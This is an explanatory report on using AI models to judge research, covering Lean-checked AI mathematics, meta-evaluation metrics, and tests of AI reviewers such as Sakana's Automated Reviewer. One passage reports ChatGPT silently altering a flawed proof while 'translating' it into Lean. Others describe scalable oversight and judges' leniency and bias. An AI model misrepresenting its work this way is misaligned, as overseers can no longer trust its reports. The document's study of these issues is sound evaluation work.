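# AI judges of research: how scientific work is evaluated with AI help, and how the evaluators are tested

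## What is being judged, and what makes a judge reliable

Research evaluation means deciding whether a paper, a proof or an experiment is correct, new and worth other people's time. Scientists have mostly done this by peer review, in which independent experts in the field read a manuscript and advise an editor or a conference committee whether to publish it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of this work. An AI judge is a language model, with its instructions and tools, that grades, ranks or criticises a piece of work. An AI reviewer is an AI judge that writes a review of a research paper.

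Volume is a large part of the reason. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the big AI conferences, received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). The committee that oversees the reviews tripled to 28,000 members, so the conference had to find about 19,000 more people in a year, most of whom were probably not experienced reviewers.

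AI systems also write a growing share of the research to be judged. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of mathematics preprints (papers that authors post before any review) acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Authors report this themselves, so the true share is probably higher. AI agents, models that use tools to work through long tasks with little supervision, now produce whole papers and proofs.

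### How far an output can be checked

A formal proof is the easiest thing to check. Its author writes it in a language that software can read, so software can check every step, and the result is the same whoever runs it. Code is a little harder to check. Anyone can run it and see whether it passes its tests, but the tests may miss a fault, and a program that runs without errors may compute the wrong quantity. Another team has to repeat an experiment to check it, which can take months, and if the repetition fails, it may be unclear which team went wrong. No procedure exists for checking a judgement of importance. Experts estimate whether a result will matter, but they often disagree, and they may have to wait ten years to find out.

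Most papers mix these. A typical machine learning paper contains code, experiments and an introduction arguing that the results matter, and the committee gives one verdict on the whole paper.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Even formal proof leaves more to judge than one would expect. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model produced most of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that it claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%.

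Specialists cannot read at that rate. Mathematicians ran a much smaller trial of AI proofs called First Proof, and Scientific American reported that experts would need days to vet the submissions and already doubted several that had looked credible at first.

OpenAI therefore supplied a second proof for many of its results in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and each step of the argument as code, and a core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. If the code compiles with no extra axioms and without the keyword "sorry", which lets an author leave a gap, then the theorem as stated in the code follows from the axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how well it is written. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 results, or about 156. According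 to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI had met a stricter standard two months earlier, when it published ten results on 1 August, each with a complete Lean proof.

Most of the difficulty is in checking that the code states the paper's claim correctly. A definition in the code can differ from the textbook definition in a way that a quick reader misses. If no object satisfies the definition, every statement about all such objects is true, and Lean will accept a proof of any such statement. Someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper. Leech and colleagues noted that four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the two matched for these results.

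A Lean proof can also differ from the English proof it is meant to formalise. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, the expression equals 1, but the wrong factorisation gives −1. ChatGPT returned code that used the correct factorisation. The code compiled, but that did not show that the submitted proof was correct.

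Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches of this kind in real work. In September OpenAI had announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and had published Lean code with the paper. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function by using four more derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the code needs five, which makes it weaker. At another point both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem probably holds, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with four derivatives cannot rely on the Lean code for it.

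Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide for any program whether it will ever stop. No algorithm can solve that problem. Their result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent two specialists from comparing one paper with its code.

Lean can't check whether a theorem matters. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. Many physicists care little about this, Hindustan Times explains, because the theory's predictions already fit the data, but mathematicians have made the question part of a million-dollar prize problem. A paper can also be unreadable even if its proof compiles. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a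 senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

Within a day of the release, OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), relaying Scientific American, credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit. According to the blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), all three withdrawn papers came from the group without Lean proofs. That is what one would hope for, though three cases are weak evidence that papers with Lean proofs are more reliable.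 Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the more than half that have no Lean proof. An advisory group of mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

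One result, about the Riemann zeta function, has been read much more closely. The function's zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed, and the result excludes zeros with a real part above 7/8, or above 11/12 in a weaker version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had "unpacked" this proof by 19 October, unlike other recent AI proofs. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) relays from Georgia Tech that Alexander Dunn, one of the mathematicians reviewing the proof, believed the 11/12 version was correct and was still checking. Dunn's earlier techniques contributed to the work, so he is well qualified to read the proof but not entirely disinterested. To estimate an error rate for the whole release, specialists would still have to read a random sample of the manuscripts in full.

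A later proof, from another company, shows that people can check whether a formal statement matches the claim. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later two organisations from the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement was easier to check because it is short and famous, unlike most research theorems. The proof came without an ordinary paper, and mathematicians will probably spend months finding out how it works, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

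### Who judges, and who tests the judge

Outside formal mathematics, there is no proof-checking kernel to run, so somebody has to read the work. AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of finding ways for limited human judgement to supervise work too large or difficult for people to check unaided. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A person might need hours to judge an AI system's work properly, and nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so developers use signals that are easier to collect but may not match what they want. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, considered systems that may be better at the task than the people supervising them. They had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable model,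 and the people with the model did better than either the model or the people alone.

The evaluator can be an AI judge working alone, a person who makes the decision with the help of a model's criticisms, or a structured expert group, in which several specialists follow a fixed procedure for making estimates, discussing them and combining them into one. AI judges are cheap and fast, but they have recurring biases. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists several, including a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to the order in which answers appear, and favouritism towards models like themselves. A model's help can also mislead the person who relies on it. Expert groups are slow and expensive, and their members can all make the same mistake.

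The evaluator therefore needs its own test, called meta-evaluation, separate from the evaluation of the work. The mathematician in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about the October release, and the model described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". Nobody can tell whether that verdict was correct without independent knowledge of whether the result holds. Silva and colleagues complain that users of AI judges rarely examine the judgements beyond comparing them with human labels. They survey methods that use further models to grade the judges, but somebody would then have to test those models as well.

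### Consistent and wrong

Two properties matter in such a test. Reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict on the same work when asked again or asked differently. Validity is how closely the verdict tracks the quality the judge is supposed to measure. A judge that tosses a coin has neither, but a judge can be perfectly reliable and still have no validity.

Verma describes a similar case. His team asked six OpenAI models to review 137 anonymised manuscripts from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), using instructions from the conference's guidelines for reviewers. Each model wrote three independent reviews of each manuscript, and the team repeated the exercise at several settings of reasoning effort or randomness. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini accepted nearly every paper, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted nearly two-thirds. A judge that accepts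 nearly every paper will almost always agree with itself, but this agreement doesn't show that it can tell good papers from bad, because it would have accepted a bad paper too.

Verma compares these figures with the conference's real acceptance rate, which was below 25%. But that rate is for the whole conference, and the 137 manuscripts may have included a larger share of accepted papers. This hardly matters for the four models that accepted almost everything, since they could not have told good papers from bad in any mixture. It could matter a great deal for o3 and GPT-5, because accepting two-thirds of the manuscripts is far too generous if a quarter deserve it but about right if two-thirds do. None of the six models is current, so the result is more useful as an example of a kind of failure than as a description of today's systems.

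### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and kappa

Suppose that a batch contains G papers that deserve to pass and B papers that deserve to fail, and that a judge correctly passes g of the good ones and correctly fails b of the bad ones. Then

accuracy = (g + b) / (G + B)

balanced accuracy = ½ × (g / G + b / B)

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good work the judge passes and the share of bad work it fails, so both groups count equally even if one is much larger. The false positive rate is the share of bad work that the judge passes, and the false negative rate is the share of good work that it fails.

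Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two judges after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the share of papers on which the two judges agree, and E is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own overall pass rate but gave verdicts at random. E equals the product of the two pass rates plus the product of the two fail rates. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance. When one of the "judges" is the list of correct answers, A is the other judge's accuracy.

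Take 100 papers of which 20 deserve acceptance, and a judge that rejects everything. It is right about the 80 bad papers, so its accuracy is 80%. It passes none of the good papers and fails all of the bad ones, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0 + 1), or 50%. For kappa, A is 0.8 and E is 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8, also 0.8, so the numerator vanishes and kappa is 0. Compare a judge that passes everything, and one that passes 14 of the 20 good papers and 16 of the 80 bad ones:

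| Judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| Passes 14 good and 16 bad papers | 78% | 75% | 0.42 |

The judge in the last row is the only one that has learned anything about the papers, but it scores lower on plain accuracy than the judge that rejects everything.

Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on the share of good papers in the batch. If half the papers were good and the judge in the last row made errors at the same rates as before, its balanced accuracy would stay at 75%, but its kappa would rise from 0.42 to 0.50. Kappas from two studies with different shares of good papers are therefore not directly comparable.

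All of these formulas take the correct answers as given. In research somebody has to supply them, and whatever a judge's verdicts are compared with is its reference standard. The usual candidates are:

- Expert ratings: they can cover any aspect of a paper, but qualified raters cost money and disagree.
- Past decisions by conferences or journals: these exist in the thousands, and they carry over the mistakes of committees that would not always agree with one another.
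- Known errors, including errors that testers plant on purpose: the judge certainly has something to find, though planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones.
- The verdict of software, such as a proof checker or a set of tests: this is exact where it exists, and most research has none.
- Grades from scientists who have already done the same research: they know the ground better than anyone and may favour their own way of doing it.
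- Later results, such as a successful replication or a retraction: these come closest to the truth and can take years to arrive.

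## Predicting accept or reject: The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer

One way to test an AI reviewer is to see how well it predicts past conference decisions. Even a good reviewer would not match them all, because committees disagree with one another. Two experiments at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, measured how often this happens.

### When two committees read the same papers

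In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS had two independent committees review about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%. Each committee accepted 43 or 44 papers in total, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

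The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and the committees did not know that any paper was being reviewed twice. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, found that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees choosing at random, with the same acceptance rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%, so the actual result was closer to chance than to perfect agreement. Many of the papers were borderline, and the disagreement falls to 16.0% if near misses count as agreement. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. The committees agreed least on which papers deserved talks or other special slots. One chose 29 papers and the other 25, and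 only three were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to individual opinion. They modelled each reviewer's score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The three parts of the score had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 when fitted to about 6,000 scores on a ten-point scale. After the chairs corrected for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

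Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the decisions had been good ones by counting the citations that the 2014 submissions had received seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to later publication, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the committees had been good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones. Citations are a crude measure of a paper's worth, but the result is a reason to trust past decisions more for weeding out weak papers than for ranking strong ones.

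### Five reviews and a verdict

The AI Scientist is a system that proposes ideas in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes up the results as a paper. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed it with researchers at several universities. To grade its papers in bulk, they built an AI reviewer called the Automated Reviewer, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

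The Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, a relatively cheap OpenAI model from 2025. The model receives a paper and the official NeurIPS reviewer guidelines, then writes five independent reviews. Each review contains a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors, several numerical scores (including an overall score from 1 to 10) and a preliminary decision. The model then reads all five reviews and decides whether to accept or reject the paper, acting as an area chair, the person at a conference who weighs a paper's reviews and recommends a decision.

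Lu and colleagues compared these verdicts with the decisions of ICLR, a conference of similar standing that publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. Because o4-mini may have seen the older papers, or even the decisions on them, during training, they tested it on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and separately on papers from 2025, which came after the training cutoff. For the human comparison, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

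F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of passed papers that deserved to pass and R is the share of deserving papers that the judge passed. AUC is the chance that a judge ranks a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one. The margins in the results are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Human (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 | Always reject, 2017–2024 | Always reject, 2025 | Random, 2017–2024 | Random, 2025 |
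|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.67 ± 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.69 ± 0.09 | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.52 ± 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
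| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 0.17 ± 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

### Reading the table

The "human" in the table is a whole committee. Excluding the 118 papers that authors withdrew from the 2021 results and scoring one committee's decisions against the other's, treated as the correct answers, gives almost exactly the figures in the human column.

On balanced accuracy, the Automated Reviewer predicts ICLR decisions about as well as one NeurIPS committee predicts another's. Lu and colleagues base their claim of human-level performance largely on this comparison. The result on papers from after the training cutoff matters more, because o4-mini cannot have memorised those decisions. Balanced accuracy was 0.69 on the older papers and 0.66 on the newer ones. Memorisation may have helped a little with the older papers, but the confidence intervals overlap and the two sets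 also differ in other ways.

However, balanced accuracy doesn't show that the human committees and the Automated Reviewer tend to make opposite errors. A human committee rejected 52% of the papers that the other committee accepted, and accepted 17% of those the other rejected. The Automated Reviewer rejected only 17% of the accepted papers but accepted about half of the rejected ones. These rates imply that it accepted about 66% of the 2025 papers, while ICLR accepted 44%.

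Plain accuracy does not favour the Automated Reviewer either. Its accuracy on the older papers was 0.65, the same as it would have got by rejecting every paper. The human committee in the 2021 experiment also did no better than rejecting every paper. With withdrawn papers excluded, both would score 0.73.

Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer beat the human committees on F1, with a p-value below 0.001. This comparison is misleading because F1 rises with the share of papers in the test set that the conference accepted. ICLR accepted 35% of the older papers and 44% of the 2025 ones, while the reference committee at NeurIPS accepted 27%. A judge that accepted every paper would get an F1 of 0.52 on the older ICLR set and 0.61 on the 2025 set, both above the human committees' 0.49. The Automated Reviewer's 0.67 on the 2025 papers is therefore a small gain over accepting everything,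 and its lead over the committees on F1 is not evidence of better judgement.

NeurIPS and ICLR also receive different submissions, so the comparison is inexact, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. They had little choice, since only ICLR publishes all its decisions and only NeurIPS has recently run the experiment with two committees. *The Review Lottery* (2026) gives the comparison some support. It uses ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how often two committees would disagree, and in the setting closest to the 2021 experiment, the estimate matches the 23.0% observed at NeurIPS.

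The 2025 test set also has a higher share of accepted papers (44%) than the conference's submissions did (32%). Withdrawals probably explain most of the gap. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, count 3,708 accepted, 5,019 rejected and 2,943 withdrawn submissions at ICLR 2025, and without the withdrawn ones the accepted share is 42%. Authors often withdraw a paper after bad reviews, so the test set probably lacks many of the weakest submissions. If those are easy to recognise, the Automated Reviewer would have a lower false positive rate on all of a conference's submissions.

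### What a pass is worth

The false positive rate matters most when good papers are scarce. Suppose 30 of 100 papers deserve acceptance and the Automated Reviewer makes errors at its 2025 rates. It passes 83% of the 30 good papers (about 25) and 52% of the 70 bad ones (about 36), so 41% of the 61 papers it passes deserve acceptance. If only 5 of the 100 papers deserve acceptance, it passes about 4 good papers and 49 bad ones. The table gives the same calculation for a committee with the human error rates.

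| Judge | Good papers per 100 | Papers passed | Share of passes that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | 30 | 61 | 41% |
| Human committee | 30 | 26 | 55% |
| Automated Reviewer | 5 | 54 | 8% |
| Human committee | 5 | 19 | 13% |

These figures assume that the error rates carry over to the new batch, and that a paper "deserves" acceptance when a conference committee would accept it. The first assumption is doubtful for a batch with 5% good papers, such as the unsorted output of an automated paper-writing system. The bad papers may be much worse than a typical ICLR rejection and easier to catch, or they may look finished but rest on broken experiments, which would make them harder to catch.

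A rejection from the Automated Reviewer is more informative than a pass, which would be a poor reason to publish a paper. In the batch with 30 good papers, the system rejects about 39, and only 5 of those are good. An editor could use it as a first filter and spare human reviewers those 39 papers, but would lose one in six of the good ones.

The Automated Reviewer also gives an overall score. Its users might lower the false positive rate by requiring a higher score for acceptance, but they would then reject more good papers.

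### Grading papers that AI wrote

Lu and colleagues then used the Automated Reviewer for its intended purpose, scoring papers written by The AI Scientist. The system wrote papers with a series of models, from GPT-4 to models released in 2025, and papers from newer models tended to score higher. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Scores also rose when the system had the computing budget to try more experiments for each paper, although the averages stayed between 3.2 and 4.0 out of 10. Lu and colleagues say the trend across models "strongly implies" that future versions will be substantially more capable. Sakana AI calls the trend a scaling law, and Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* describes the reviewer as a "credible, scalable proxy for human expert judgment".

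The ICLR test does not support a conclusion this strong. It covered papers that researchers had submitted to a conference in the ordinary way, and did not directly test how the Automated Reviewer handles papers by AI. Newer models write more fluently and make fewer formatting mistakes. If fluent writing raises the score, scores would go up even if the research stayed the same. The rise in scores with computing budget has a similar problem. GPT-4o helps to choose which experiments the system pursues, and a language model selects the best version at the end of each stage. A larger budget gives these models more versions to choose from, and if they favor the same qualities as o4-mini, the final scores will rise for reasons that human readers may not care about.

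Better models can be expected to write better papers, so the direction of the trend is probably right. But its measured size depends on the Automated Reviewer, which nobody had calibrated on this kind of paper.

The Agents4Science conference, which required an AI system as the main author of every submission, came closer to a test on AI-written work. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed all 253 complete submissions on a scale from 1 to 6. The organisers had first tuned the instructions on human-written ICLR papers until the models' scores correlated well with human scores. On the AI-written papers, the models still gave very different scores under identical instructions, averaging 2.30 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude and 4.23 for Gemini. The average correlation between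 pairs of models was 0.48, so they agreed moderately on which papers were better, despite disagreeing on how good the papers were.

Human experts then read the 79 papers with an average AI score of at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews. GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73, which is more than half the scale. Gemini called one submission "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the positive results. The organisers used both sets of reviews to choose 48 papers.

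Experts did not score the 174 papers that the AI scores had screened out, so the human scores cannot show how many good papers the models missed. Bianchi and colleagues give one clear sign that AI-written papers have faults of their own. In about 56% of the submissions, an automated check found at least one reference that it could not match to a real publication. Some of those may be false alarms, but a judge validated on ordinary conference papers would have been tested on few invented references.

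### Three manuscripts at a workshop

With the organisers' permission, Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results and the limits of deep learning. Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference, with lower standards for acceptance. This one accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones.

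One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. It reported a failed attempt to make neural networks generalise better, which suited the workshop's theme. The other two fell short. The team had agreed in advance to withdraw all three whatever the outcome. Lu and colleagues write that, according to the organisers, the workshop would in all likelihood have accepted the high-scoring paper. But Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) adds that the organisers skipped the final meta-review because they knew about the planned withdrawal, and that they could in theory still have rejected the paper.

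People also chose which manuscripts to submit. The system wrote each paper without human edits, but the team picked the most promising outputs at every stage and checked that the code did what the idea required. The one-in-three acceptance rate is therefore for hand-picked papers. It is also low for this workshop, where three typical submissions would have produced about two acceptances on average, and at least one acceptance 97% of the time.

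The team also reviewed the manuscripts by the main conference's standards and concluded that none met them. They found an elementary mistake in the references, which credited a well-known type of neural network from 1997 to a 2016 textbook. The workshop result shows that a selected AI-written paper could satisfy three human reviewers in 2025. Three papers are far too few to validate the Automated Reviewer by comparing its scores with human ones.

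### How newer models use the scale

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared three models newer than o4-mini with human reviewers. They used 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, matched by topic: 100 rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 chosen for talks. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once, with web search turned off. All three rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, with medians of 6 and 4 for GPT-5.4 and Claude, and 8 and 6 for Gemini. Gemini gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8. Newer models can therefore still be lenient, though leniency varies a good deal between companies.

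None of the three distinguished talks from posters. Human ratings did, with a median of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters, but the comparison gives the humans an advantage. The conference could see their ratings when it chose the talks, so the ratings were bound to match the choice to some extent. The human figure is also an average over several reviewers, which can take finer values than one model's single score. In the 2021 experiment, two human committees agreed on almost none of their choices for special slots, so the distinction between talks and posters may not be worth reproducing.

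The models also used less of the scale. Human ratings ran from 0 to 10, but no model gave a 0 or a 10. Żurawicki and colleagues studied 11,000 reviews that five other models wrote of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. Those ratings also varied less than human ones, and they were higher on average. A judge that rarely uses the ends of the scale is of little help in finding the few papers that stand out.

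Żurawicki and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works for ordered scores and more than two raters. Human reviewers of the same paper reached 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS. With GPT-5 the figures were 0.36 and 0.26, so its scores agreed with the human scores about as well as the human scores agreed with each other. DeepSeek-V3 reached only 0.14 and 0.12.

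They also gave the models two versions of the instructions. GPT-5's scores under the two versions agreed reasonably well for ICLR papers (0.76) and less well for NeurIPS papers (0.47). For the other four models the agreement was near zero or negative, so their scores depended more on the wording of the instructions than on the paper. Such a judge is unreliable even if its scores under one prompt resemble human scores.

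Instructions matter in other ways too. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, had three open-weight models score 1,500 submissions to ICLR 2024 under different guidelines. They measured the typical distance between a model's score and the average human score as a root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. The official NeurIPS guidelines worked best, as it happens the ones the Automated Reviewer uses:

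| Model | No guidelines | NeurIPS | ICLR | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.06 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3.86 | 2.72 | 2.91 | 3.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.58 | 2.51 | 2.89 | 3.32 |

Guidelines reduced the error in eight of the nine cases. The exception was the smaller Qwen model, which did slightly worse with the guidelines of ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for language-processing conferences, than with no guidelines. When Li and colleagues rewrote the official texts as bullet-pointed instructions, the NeurIPS version lost its advantage, and its errors rose to between 3.08 and 3.32. Its earlier success must have depended partly on its phrasing or layout, and not only on its criteria.

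The models did worst when they used a point system with checklists that a language model had distilled from past human reviews. They added a point for each of a paper's strengths, subtracted one for each weakness, and rescaled the total to get the score. Errors rose to between 3.92 and 4.62, compared with 3.06 to 3.69 for the same checklists without the point system.

All of these errors are large. A judge that gave every paper the average score would be wrong by the standard deviation of the papers' scores. If ICLR scores vary as NeurIPS scores did in Cortes and Lawrence's model, the average of three reviews has a variance of 1.28 + (0.24 + 1.27) / 3, or about 1.78, and a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The best result in the table is an error of 2.07. The models may still have put the papers in a sensible order, because a judge that scores every paper two points too high has a large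 error but ranks the papers perfectly. Li and colleagues' measure combines generosity with ranking mistakes, so a guideline that lowers the error may only have made the model less generous.

Even if models and human reviewers gave the same scores, their reasons could differ. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez grouped the weaknesses named in each review and found that the models' reviews more often cited missing comparisons with existing methods, while human reviews more often cited the cost of computing. In Żurawicki and colleagues' data, GPT-5 listed about ten weaknesses per paper and human reviewers between five and six. GPT-5's lists covered 93% of the human points, as matched by another model. Specialists would have to read the criticisms one at a time to judge whether the additional points were real flaws or padding.

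## AI reviews rated by their readers: ICLR 2025, AAAI-26 and rapidPeer

A specialist needs hours to check every criticism in a review, so most large tests of AI reviews have instead asked the authors, committee members and editors who read them which ones they found useful, accurate or thorough. Their answers are quick to collect and, unlike past decisions, indicate whether the advice helped.

### Feedback on reviewers' drafts at ICLR 2025

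At ICLR 2025 the AI system read the reviews that people had written and suggested improvements. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024. Two calls drafted suggestions, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed mistakes and nitpicking, and a fifth put the result in order. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It did not add its own criticisms of the papers. Reviewers received the suggestions privately an hour after submitting a review and could ignore them.

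The organisers divided the papers at random into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. About 3,500 reviews in the feedback group received none, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Because the assignment was random, the suggestions almost certainly caused most of the difference.

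The evidence that the reviews got better is weaker. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues drew those 100 only from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. The revised versions also tended to be longer, by an average of 80 words among all reviewers who made changes. Thakkar and colleagues cite research in which people who rated reviews were strongly biased by length. Across the whole feedback group, including reviewers who ignored the advice, reviews grew by 14 words more than in the control group.

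ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar call this consistent with the system's purpose, which was to improve the discussion between authors and reviewers, not to argue for or against a paper. Authors did write slightly longer replies to reviewers in the feedback group. The committee may still have accepted different papers than it would have without the feedback, and the trial can't show whether its choices improved.

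In 2026, ICML, another large machine learning conference, tested two rules on reviewers' use of language models. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), one rule banned the models from reviewing altogether, while the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 13 of 63 AI conferences banned reviewers from using AI, 32 allowed some uses and 17 had no policy. Of 48 medical journals, 28 had a ban.

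Among the papers and reviewers that ICML assigned at random, the choice of rule made almost no difference to acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) or average scores (3.31 and 3.32). But in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted to at least one forbidden use. The trial therefore measured the effect of announcing a rule, which may be much smaller than the effect of AI assistance.

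### How the AAAI-26 system wrote a review

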